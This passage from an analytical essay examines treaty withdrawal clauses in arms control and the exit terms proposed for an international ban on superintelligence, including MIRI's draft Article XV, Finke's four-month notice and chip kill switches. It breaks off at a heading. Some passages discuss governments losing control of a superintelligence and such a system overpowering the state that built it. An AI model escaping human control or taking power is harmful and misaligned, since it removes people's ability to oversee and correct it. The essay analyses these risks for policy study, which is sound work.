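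| North Korea, NPT, 1993 and 2003 | Military exercise and biased inspectors; later, American threats | Nuclear weapons without inspection | Suspended a day early in 1993; one day in 2003 | Very probably, undeclared plutonium | Talks and aid; sanctions after the 2006 test | About 50 warheads by 2025 |
| United States, ABM Treaty, 2001–02 | Missiles and weapons of mass destruction in third states | Freedom to test and build defenses | Six months, honored | No; the Pentagon postponed tests | Mild Russian criticism, end of START II, a new treaty | 44 interceptors by 2017; new Russian weapons |
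| United States, INF Treaty, 2019 | Russia's banned missile | The same, and China's missiles | Six months, but suspended from the first day | Research, then components during suspension | Allied support; Russia suspended too | First test after 16 days, deployment abroad after almost five years |
| Russia, New START, 2023 | American hostility, attacks on bases | Ending inspections while American limits continued | None | Possibly a small excess of warheads in 2024 | Limited countermeasures | Treaty expired in 2026 with no successor |
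| Five NATO members, landmine convention, 2025–26 | Military threat from Russia and Belarus | The same | Six months, honored | None known | Objections from supporters of the ban | Free to use mines |
| Ukraine, landmine convention, 2025 | War as a change of circumstances | Need for mines at the front | None; suspension instead | Yes, it accepted American mines | Legal objections from several parties | Still a party |
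| Iran, NPT, 2025–26 (threat only) | Attacks on its nuclear sites, restored sanctions | Leverage and domestic pressure | None given | Found in non-compliance; no known bomb | Russia and China discouraged it | Still a party |

Other parties never stopped a government determined to leave. Even the American assurances that led North Korea to suspend its notice in 1993 only delayed its exit.

States waited out the notice period when the delay did them little harm, as Japan did in the 1930s and the United States did under the ABM Treaty. Governments that wanted to act immediately avoided the wait by suspending the treaty or, in North Korea's case, by claiming to have already completed the notice period. The five NATO members are a partial exception. They feared an attack and still waited six months, but the wartime rule was a reason to give notice early.

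Most of the states had also begun preparing before they left, often lawfully, because their treaties allowed research or design. The ABM Treaty was stricter because it prohibited many tests, and the United States did hold back on testing while bound by it.

States that broke a treaty while still belonging to it, as Russia did with the INF Treaty and North Korea did with the NPT, gained much longer head starts than states that left openly.

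The quality of a state's reasons had little effect on how others responded. Russia reacted mildly to the American withdrawal in 2001, though the case for it was weak, and China protected North Korea, whose case was weaker still. In 2019, however, the evidence against Russia did make the American exit easier for NATO governments to accept.

### Why states write exit clauses

Eight cases are too few to establish what exit clauses do, so political scientists and lawyers have looked for patterns across thousands of treaties. They start from the idea that an exit clause is a form of insurance. Helfer (2005) explains in *Exiting Treaties* that a government cannot know when it signs how a treaty will turn out. If it can leave easily when things go badly, it is more willing to join and to accept substantial limits.

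A withdrawal clause weakens every party's promise, because any party may leave, or threaten to, whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient. Partners who expect this have less reason to commit resources to complying. If drafters make leaving too easy, cooperation may collapse, but if they make it too hard, some states will refuse to join and others will cheat when compliance becomes more burdensome.

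A long notice period is one compromise, because it preserves the right to leave but gives the other parties time to respond before the treaty stops binding the departing state, which reduces the gain from a sudden exit. It should help most with what political scientists call enforcement problems, of which arms control is a standard example. In these, each state would do best by breaking the rules while the others keep them.

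The negotiating history fits the insurance theory. Harriman warned in 1963 that the Senate might reject a test ban without a withdrawal clause, and the NPT's clause helped persuade West Germany and Italy to join. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a negotiator who wants such a clause has an incentive to say his country cannot join without one.

Helfer also asks why any government would withdraw openly if it could cheat in secret and probably escape detection. Part of his answer is that withdrawal is lawful, so it gives the other parties no breach to retaliate against and may do little harm to a state's reputation for keeping its word. But a secret violator keeps the benefit of the others' restraint, as Russia did under the INF Treaty.

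### How often states leave, and how much notice they give

States leave treaties more often than lawyers once assumed. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, a withdrawal occurred every ten days on average. But of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 percent, had ever had a member withdraw. The share was higher for older treaties, reaching 14 percent for those concluded in the first five years after the war.

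Many of these exits had no political importance. Foreign ministries sometimes clear out obsolete agreements, and a state that ratifies a revised labor convention may automatically leave the old one. The count excludes bilateral treaties, including most of the important arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow. Of the departures in the table, only North Korea's could be among the 1,547.

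In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Koremenos and Nau examined how governments design exit clauses, using a random sample of 142 treaties from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's public register. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reports that 60 percent of the sample had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights agreements contained one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The most common notice periods were six and twelve months. He adds that most of the treaties were bilateral, which may have lowered the share with a clause.

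Koremenos and Nau found that treaties dealing with an enforcement problem were more likely to require long notice, as the theory predicts. They also found that waiting periods, the time after a treaty begins when no party may give notice, were longer in treaties that addressed a commitment problem. A commitment problem arises when a government might later be tempted to abandon a policy it wants now. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) reports that the study of notice periods covered 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental.

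Weapons treaties fit the finding on notice periods poorly. The temptation to cheat is as strong in arms control as anywhere, yet of the nine treaties with a supreme-interest clause compared earlier, only the 2017 nuclear ban requires as much as twelve months' notice. This is probably because waiting is more dangerous in arms control. Limiting its fishing for another year loses a government some income, but a government that must wait a year while a rival arms may lose a war. Negotiators have to consider that their own country could be the one that leaves as well as the one left behind.

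Long notice does not seem to discourage states from joining environmental agreements. Peacock and colleagues coded the withdrawal clauses of 619 such agreements and modeled which ones each state signed between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods. But only about 2 percent, roughly a dozen treaties, required more than twelve months, and something else about those few may have attracted signatures. Peacock and colleagues also assume that agreeing to 24 months' notice burdens a state little more than agreeing to 12, which is reasonable for environmental rules but hardly reasonable for a promise not to arm.

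The same study found that states prefer withdrawal terms they have accepted before. Treaty experts may favor familiar wording because it confirms their earlier advice or because they are used to it. This preference would help explain why negotiators reused the 1963 formula in treaties as different as the ABM Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, argues instead that states tailor such provisions closely to the problem they face. For supreme-interest clauses, habit seems to explain the wording better, though tailoring may partly explain the varied notice periods.

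A long delay can also outlast the government that wants to leave. The Paris Agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required one year's notice. President Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. His successor rejoined, and the United States was out for just 107 days (Huikuri 2023). By Trump's second term the three-year bar had expired, so he needed only the year's notice, and the United States left again in January 2026. The delay worked the first time because an election fell near its end. It would be less effective against a government that expected to stay in power, or one whose opponents shared its policy.

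### What leaving costs

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* examines whether other states cooperate less with a country after it leaves a treaty. It covers 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations from 1945 to 2010 and focuses on 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty that others stayed in. It measures cooperation by counting how many of the treaties the departing state already belongs to are ratified by other states.

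Schmidt used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in ratifications among the remaining members after an exit and subtracts the change among similar states outside the treaty over the same years. This removes trends that affect both groups. The remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the departing state over the seven years from its announcement. For an average treaty with 25 members, that is about 339 ratifications instead of 368, or roughly one fewer per member. The gap was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and reached 9.8 percent after four years.

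States outside the treaty did not change their behavior. If withdrawal gave a country a general reputation for unreliability, these states should also have become more cautious, since every withdrawal is public. Schmidt concludes that withdrawal damages a country's relations specifically with the treaty's other members. The effect was larger for exits by major powers and from treaties with many members. Ratifications did not generally decline before the exit, which makes it less likely that relations had already worsened. However, the method cannot exclude every hidden difference between members and outsiders.

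In 1966, France withdrew from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. President Lyndon Johnson ordered his officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still sought harsher terms from France in the negotiations that followed. Japan and other friendly states outside the alliance stayed quiet, and the Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would gladly sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France. The damage was temporary, and NATO members' ratifications with France had recovered by 1972, after Charles de Gaulle's death.

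Losing an average of one ratification per partner over seven years is a real diplomatic setback. That prospect might restrain a government with a minor grievance, but it would do little to restrain one that believed its survival was at stake.

### How far the findings apply to weapons

Only 9 of Schmidt's 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones. The paper also finds that leaving an economic or security treaty reduces cooperation on other subjects, but this result comes almost entirely from the economic cases. The data again exclude bilateral treaties such as the ABM Treaty. Russia signed a new arms agreement with the United States within six months of the US notice of withdrawal from that treaty, although the average result would suggest less cooperation.

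Findings about security agreements in general may not hold for disarmament agreements. Koremenos reports that 63 percent of disarmament agreements give an international organization a formal role in monitoring, but less than a quarter of other security agreements do. A government thinking of leaving a disarmament treaty therefore often has inspectors to remove, which makes its intentions more visible.

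Most of the consequences of leaving a weapons treaty are also not written in the treaty. Koremenos (2014) asks why states wrote detailed punishments into the International Coffee Agreements but none into the NPT, and argues that they may omit such provisions by design and rely on informal punishment. North Korea's case is consistent with this, since the NPT contained no penalty and the sanctions came from the Security Council. A study that counts clauses or later ratifications will miss sanctions, military threats and a rival's decision to arm, which probably matter most to a government considering a banned weapon.

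Leaving is also easier to reverse in other fields. Helfer describes several states that left an organization and came back, among them Iceland, which quit the international whaling convention in 1992 and rejoined ten years later. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984 and returned in 2003 after the agency had addressed its complaints. No state has rejoined any of the arms control treaties in the table after leaving. North Korea has not returned to the NPT, and the ABM and INF treaties no longer exist. Once a state has built the weapon a treaty restricted, its rivals have usually adjusted their own forces, and returning would require negotiating a new agreement.

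The insurance argument seems to carry over best to arms control treaties, because their negotiators made it themselves. The evidence on notice periods and diplomatic damage is a much weaker guide, because it comes mainly from treaties under which a state can safely wait and can survive a partner's departure.

### Exits that never happened

A list of departures makes withdrawal clauses look weaker than they are, because it includes only the governments that decided to leave. There is usually no public record of a government that considered leaving but stayed because it found its reasons too weak or the likely response too damaging. Helfer's data similarly exclude notices that states revoked before they took effect and threats that never became notices. The United States, for example, gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, but revoked the notice after winning the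 changes it wanted to airlines' liability.

A few decisions to stay in arms control treaties are publicly known. President Clinton did not withdraw from the ABM Treaty when Russia refused to amend it, and no president has invoked the condition he named in 1995 for leaving the nuclear test ban. The withdrawal clause may have contributed to this restraint by requiring a public explanation, but a government could just as well have stayed because the treaty still served its interests.

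Overall, membership has been stable. About 190 states have joined the NPT, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. No state has left the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention, although all three contain a supreme-interest clause and require only about three months' notice. The small number of exits in more than half a century suggests that the clause alone does not make treaties fragile.

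That record is also biased, however, because states choose which treaties to join. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the NPT and built nuclear weapons. Most states that joined had no nuclear weapons programme to give up, so their continued membership is little evidence of whether the clause could keep a state that badly wanted a bomb from withdrawing.

A state can also violate a treaty without giving notice of withdrawal, as the Soviet Union and Syria both did. The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, ratified it in 1975, and ran a vast secret germ weapons programme for years afterwards. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

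The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so a violator can usually keep its programme hidden and has little reason to leave. Inspection makes leaving more attractive, as it apparently did for North Korea in 1993 and for Russia under New START. Inspections under the INF Treaty had ended years before Russia began to violate it, and Russia stayed in. Stronger verification might therefore reduce secret violations but lead to more open withdrawals.

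## The withdrawal terms proposed for a superintelligence ban

A ban on superintelligence would depend on close inspection, which may lead a dissatisfied member to leave openly instead of cheating in secret. No such ban exists, but a few researchers have drafted or outlined one, and they disagree about how easy it should be to leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest draft. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft's withdrawal clause, Article XV, repeats the supreme-interest formula of 1963 and adds conditions that go beyond any the authors found in earlier treaties.

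### Compute limits and a council of two

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft limits things that inspectors can count, mainly the floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) used to train a model. Parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training run above 10²³ FLOP on an existing model. They would report runs above 10²² FLOP to an international technical body for approval and monitoring.

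These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum computation. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the maximum. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year.

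Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so reaching the banned level would take them two years at full speed. A data center with 100,000 H100s running at half speed would reach it in under six hours. Members could keep such data centers to run existing models, so a member that stopped complying would already have most of what it needed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that this makes the breakout time too short.

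An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Other states could join the agreement, and the Council could invite some of them to its discussions, but they would have no vote. Amendments would take effect for all parties as soon as the two Council members agreed on them.

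### What Article XV requires

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, although the restrictions are meant to end once the danger has passed. The proposal suggests keeping them until, among other things, there is a consensus that methods of controlling superintelligence work.

The condition for withdrawal is the usual supreme-interest formula, as self-judging as the NPT's. The draft requires less of a departing state in one respect: the notice goes only to the technical body and need not describe the events that prompted it. Leaving out the events is hard to defend, because the remaining members would want to respond differently depending on why a state left. It might leave because an outsider was close to building superintelligence, because it had caught another member cheating, or because its own scientists thought they could build superintelligence safely.

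The notice period is twelve months, the same as in the 2017 nuclear ban and four times as long as in the NPT. Its main purpose is to give the departing state time to dismantle much of its AI industry. During the year, that state must help the technical body and the Council's members certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move all its large chip clusters, and equipment such as advanced chip-making machines, to a place under Council-approved control or permanently disable them. This includes clusters that have only run permitted models.

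The duty to give up equipment on withdrawal would not automatically cover Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not expected to be a party to the agreement. The proposal suggests that it instead declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, as it has done with the NPT. Unless that declaration repeated the terms of Article XV, Taiwan could cancel it without giving up any equipment.

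The last paragraph of Article XV leaves a former member exposed to what the draft calls Protective Actions. Article XII allows a party to take these actions when it has credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence or about to start. Protective Actions include sabotaging AI development with cyber operations, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, a government must first try other approaches, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it may not use the threat as a pretext to annex territory or change a regime. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each action.

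### Whether this is still a right to withdraw

A state that withdrew under Article XV would no longer have to admit inspectors, restrict its researchers or refrain from retaliating against Protective Actions. But it would not escape the ban, because it would have no large clusters left and would risk an attack if it used new ones for forbidden work.

Scher and colleagues write that a departing state forgoes its right to AI infrastructure and would have to negotiate separately over anything further, such as a way to avoid Protective Actions. This is consistent with Article I, which also denies such infrastructure to states that never join. If departing states could keep it, a government could join to obtain chips and then leave with them. After North Korea left the NPT, France proposed that a departing state lose the nuclear equipment other countries had supplied. Under the MIRI draft, a departing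 state would also lose the AI infrastructure it built itself.

In its summary, MIRI presents Article XV as a process for orderly withdrawal and one of several alternatives to military conflict. Avoiding conflict is the best argument for the terms. If other governments believe that a state with large clusters could endanger everyone, they may attack it when it withdraws. Giving up the clusters under supervision would remove their reason to attack.

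The clause gives members little of the insurance that exit clauses normally provide. Harriman wanted an exit clause in 1963 so that the United States could respond if other countries kept testing. But if the United States wanted to leave this agreement because an outsider was close to superintelligence, it would have to dismantle its data centers while still facing that danger.

Smaller members would have even less protection. The United States and China could tighten the rules without their consent, and a member that objected could leave only by giving up its chips.

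In an online discussion of the draft, one critic asked why any superpower would hand over power that it could never take back. One of the authors replied that the draft assumes leaders who are already alarmed about superintelligence, and that staying out would be unattractive because states that refused to join would either get no AI chips or risk having others disrupt their AI work. The author also admitted having little confidence in these particular withdrawal terms. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version with almost the same Article XV, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence. Its writers describe themselves as neither policymakers nor well-versed in international law.

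That inexperience shows in Article XV, which does not settle what happens if a state gives notice, waits twelve months and keeps its chips. The state remains a party if surrendering them is a condition of withdrawal, but if surrender is only a duty, it leaves in breach, much as North Korea arguably did in 2003, having expelled the inspectors the previous December. The clause also gives a hesitant government a reason to dismantle nothing until the last weeks, because it can revoke its notice but cannot restore chips it has destroyed. For most of the year, the other members would then face a departing state that still had all its equipment.

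A state might also avoid Article XV by suspending the agreement in response to another party's material breach, as the United States did with the INF Treaty. Treaty law could allow this, and the state would then not have to wait twelve months or give up any chips. The drafters could close this route, since treaties may set their own rules for responding to a breach, but Article XV does not mention suspension.

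### Force against a state that has left

A treaty can bind a state after it leaves if the state agreed to this when it joined. Under the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends a state's obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise. For example, the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Investors have brought claims against Italy under the treaty since it left in 2016.

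The duty to give up chips is simpler still, because the state would perform it while a party to the treaty. Article XV contains no promise never to rebuild, though the drafters could have added one. It only leaves the former member "subject to Protective Actions", so the article's legality depends on whether other states may use force.

The UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization, and it prevails over any conflicting treaty. A state can consent to foreign military action on its territory, and a few treaties arguably contain such consent in advance. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to take action to restore Cyprus's constitutional order, though lawyers dispute whether that right included force. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. Even if a state validly consented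 to Article XII as a member, it could argue that it withdrew that consent when it left.

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a non-party without its consent. Article XII nevertheless refers to non-parties acting in violation of articles that do not bind them.

The draft therefore relies on self-defense, which the Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but training an AI model is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly that states may have to act before anyone builds it. In support, under their definitions, any unauthorized work above the training limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. Members can accept that presumption among themselves, but it does not make a training run an armed attack under the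 Charter.

The proposal cites the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. These show that governments use force against weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. The Security Council condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The proposal also cites Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but the Council imposed that resolution's sanctions under the UN Charter, not the NPT, and did not authorize force.

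A possible reply is that no government would let a legal objection stop it from preventing human extinction. The paper argues that no agreement can keep a party from doing what it thinks its security requires, and it favors stating the threat openly so that it deters more effectively and comes with limits. The deterrence argument is reasonable, but written permission could also make it easier to justify an attack on thin evidence, because the attacker judges the evidence and the Council reviews the action only later.

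### If the United States or China leaves

The draft's institutions would fail if either of the two Council members, the United States and China, wanted to leave or cheat. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours, but only after the whole Council has approved the visit, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The consensus rule would also let either country block a finding that it had violated the agreement, an order to give up hardware, or a ruling against its own use of force. Article XV does not take away a Council member's vote during its notice period, so a departing member could help decide who took control of its chips.

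The version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It* proposed a council of fifteen, with seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. A majority could order an inspection anywhere, and no member had a veto. Scher and colleagues replaced this with a council of two to reflect what they call geopolitical realities. They were probably right that neither Washington nor Beijing would join a body that could outvote it, but the change left nobody with authority over the two countries that matter most.

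The draft relies on the United States and China to watch each other. Each would use its own intelligence services to verify compliance and would receive everything the technical body learned. Inspectors would also have continuing access to the monitored data centers, at least at first, so either government would probably notice if the other began breaking the rules.

Responding would be much harder if the United States or China withdrew than if a small state did. Airstrikes on a small state's data centers are conceivable, but striking either power would risk nuclear war. A state that had left would also no longer be bound by its promise not to retaliate. More likely, the remaining power would impose sanctions, attempt sabotage or resume its own AI development, which would end the ban. According to the proposal, if one country leaves to race towards superintelligence, others might follow.

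They also admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build. North Korea left the NPT, they write, and the consequences "did not prove sufficient" to stop its weapons programme. Sanctions that failed against one of the world's poorest countries are unlikely to keep either of the two largest economies in a ban.

### Why Finke proposes four months

Finke would make leaving much easier. Under this plan, NATO's members and China would adopt a five-year limit on the computation used to train AI. A new organization would meanwhile propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw over extraordinary events on four months' notice and would not have to give up its chips.

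Finke bases the four-month notice period on a hypothetical emergency in which a state outside the agreement, until then far behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts to build a data center for them. The members would need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. Finke assumes a limit equal to roughly what one American data center contributes to a current frontier training run. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale center takes twelve months, but builders have completed one frontier facility in about four, so Finke uses the shorter time. The NPT requires three months' notice, which Finke mistakenly gives as six.

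The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. It allows no time for members to notice the construction and decide what to do. It would also fail under MIRI's much lower limit, because about 200 H100s running at half speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in four months, and an outsider could house that many in an existing building. Finke warns that construction could become faster, particularly if the agreement restricts smaller data centers.

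Finke and the MIRI team propose such different notice periods because they have different departing states in mind. Finke considers a law-abiding member that has to leave because an outsider is catching up, so each extra month of notice helps the outsider. The MIRI team considers a member that leaves to build superintelligence, so each extra month gives the others time to remove its chips or prepare to stop it. Under a self-judging clause, the same notice period has to apply to both. Drafters could shorten the period when inspectors confirmed that an outsider had passed the limit, but then someone other than the departing state would judge its reasons, which governments have refused to accept since 1963.

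The MIRI draft and Finke also make different assumptions about enforcement. The MIRI draft would use export controls and, if necessary, force to stop non-members from developing superintelligence, so no member should need to leave the treaty to keep up with a non-member. Finke assumes that members cannot halt each other's AI development and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Strict exit terms could then backfire, because a government that cannot leave on acceptable terms is more likely to cheat.

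Finke would drop the withdrawal clause and rely on the fixed term if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversy over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is an odd example, because it had an exit clause and Japan used it. Its minimum term supports the proposal better, because it probably delayed Japan's exit by several years.

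The drawback of a fixed term, as New START showed, is that the limits lapse unless every party agrees to continue them. Finke acknowledges that companies expecting no renewal could spend the final years preparing to expand, and that anyone hoping to influence the decision would know when to apply pressure. The MIRI draft avoids this by keeping the ban in force until the Council changes it, but joining would be riskier for a government.

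### Physical barriers to leaving

Scher and colleagues left stronger measures out of their text but describe several that worried parties could add. These would make leaving physically difficult, so the ban would depend less on a departing state's cooperation.

One proposal is for American and Chinese officials to install shut-off devices in each other's chip clusters, so that either country could permanently disable the other's chips. Switching off a computer remotely is easy, but it is much harder to build a switch that a government cannot remove from a data center it controls and that no hacker can trigger. A recent dispute suggests that such devices would also be unwelcome. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

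A state that accepted such a device would let a rival destroy much of its AI capacity, perhaps during a crisis unrelated to AI. If both sides feared this, each would have a reason to use its switch first. A false alarm could also do lasting damage, because the shutdown is permanent.

Another option is to build new chips with locks that need regular approval from several countries. If a state left the agreement, the others would stop approving its licenses, and its chips would stop working without anyone sending a destructive command or launching an attack. Parts of this technology exist. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a license, but those locks only have to resist customers, not governments. The MIRI researchers judge that today's AI chips are probably not secure against a determined state, and they list licensing hardware among the technologies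 that still need research. The proposed locks also would not affect existing chips.

Under a licensing system, a state would depend on foreign approval for the daily operation of its data centers. If a single refusal could stop the chips, any licensor could use the threat of refusal as leverage in a trade dispute. If stopping the chips took several refusals, a withdrawing state's allies could keep its chips running. The parties would have to choose between these risks when they designed the chip locks.

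Parties could also keep important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement. This option needs the least new technology, since companies already run large data centers abroad. It also has a nuclear precedent in Iran's agreement with the major powers, under which Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015. This put the uranium out of Iran's reach, but Iran kept centrifuges and later produced more.

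The owner would give up physical control of its chips and have to send sensitive data abroad. It is also hard to name a host that both the United States and China would trust and that could resist pressure from either. The host might seize the chips and use them itself.

These barriers would be useful even if a government could eventually defeat them. A lock that took a year to defeat would give other states as much time to respond as MIRI's notice period does, even if the government gave no notice. But the barriers would cover only chips that the parties knew about. In 2026, Finke still only hoped that governments would build such infrastructure, and designed the proposal to work without it.

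### Other proposals and official positions in 2026

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a simpler deterrent. Governments would publicly agree to punish anyone who broke an AI agreement, with penalties larger than the violator's gains. Manheim thinks this would reinforce any other agreement without requiring new institutions. However, a state that had gained superintelligence might be too powerful to punish. Manheim answers that the agreement would also signal to a future superintelligence how to remedy the violation that created it, but this works only if the system respects an agreement its makers broke.

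Governments had accepted much less by the autumn of 2026. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not show that the talks are about superintelligence in particular. It was also unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

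Days later, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a newspaper column, Mahmood (2026) points out that it does not legally compel the signatories to act. Neither the dialogue nor the accord needs a withdrawal clause, because a participant can stop taking part.

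World leaders also called for restraint at the United Nations in September. In *Statement*, written for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had refused to cooperate with China despite the progress at the summit.

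According to Mahmood, American policymakers want to lead China by up to two years before they negotiate, compared with an estimated six to twelve months now. With a two-year lead, the United States could probably accept a short notice period for withdrawal, because China could not overtake it within a few months. China would probably have more to fear from a sudden American exit, which would give it reason to insist on long notice or physical barriers.

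## Whether a ban could hold a state that thinks a breakthrough is near

The withdrawal terms would matter most if a member of the ban concluded that it could soon build superintelligence. Pessimists expect the ban to fail at that point. Their argument has four premises:

1. The state judges for itself whether its reasons for leaving are good enough.
2. It expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage over every rival.
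3. The other members cannot respond before it finishes.
4. The penalties they can impose cost less than the prize is worth.

If all four are true, a government that puts its own security first will leave or cheat, whatever the treaty says.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024 in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He wrote that governments alarmed enough to sign one would also understand that a country a few months behind might stay behind for good. He argued that "breakout" is too easy in a close race, because each side would want to rush ahead and would fear that the other was about to.

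Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years and then offer China a deal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he seems to assume China would not start a preventive war before the United States finished. His own premises make that doubtful, since a state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to attack as well as to race.

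### The state as its own judge

The first premise is correct, since every supreme-interest clause since 1963 has left the decision to the state that wants to leave. But this matters less than it seems, because a self-judging clause settles only whether an exit is lawful. The other members can still decide what the exit means and how to respond. A stricter clause would not help much, because a government that expected to dominate the world would be unlikely to give up just because a court had found its reasons inadequate.

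The premise also treats a state as a single decision-maker. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in their model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, but concede that real governments contain many people with their own contests to win. A ruling party facing an election may prefer a short-term gain that harms the country later. A divided government might hesitate to withdraw, but an American president can leave an arms control treaty without a vote, so one overconfident leader could take the country out.

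### Whether winning would be worth it

Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage of a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's, and it destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31 of its own. He thinks a country with superintelligence could probably also find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, so even a nuclear arsenal would not protect the rival.

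Rendall and colleagues report doubts that a breakthrough would give a state a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could adopt countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and other writers expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. Even if these doubts are justified, a ban could still fail, because a government decides whether to leave based on what it expects to gain.

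In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and argue that this makes building it too risky. A system that could overpower every great power's military could also overpower the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew very fast, since slow progress would let rivals catch up or intervene. But fast growth leaves less time to work out how to control the system, and a race draws money and people away from that work.

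They also warn that rivals might attack the builder before it finished, and that even if the system obeyed, the few people who controlled it would gain enormous power over their own country. That would defeat the purpose of a project meant to protect democracy.

From this Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their numerical illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should comply whenever it thinks the chance that its rival is complying is greater than one in nine. Inspection could therefore be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement.

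That result depends on the probabilities assumed, and another example in the same paper gives the opposite result. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as a loss of control. Katzke and Futerman say that a government that thinks only of its own survival will then build it. A ban that worked would lower the 20 percent, and once it fell below 10 percent the same reasoning would favor restraint. The argument about shared danger thus depends on how well members can reassure one another.

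Governments may also accept more danger than the argument supposes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. It compares this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

### A worked example

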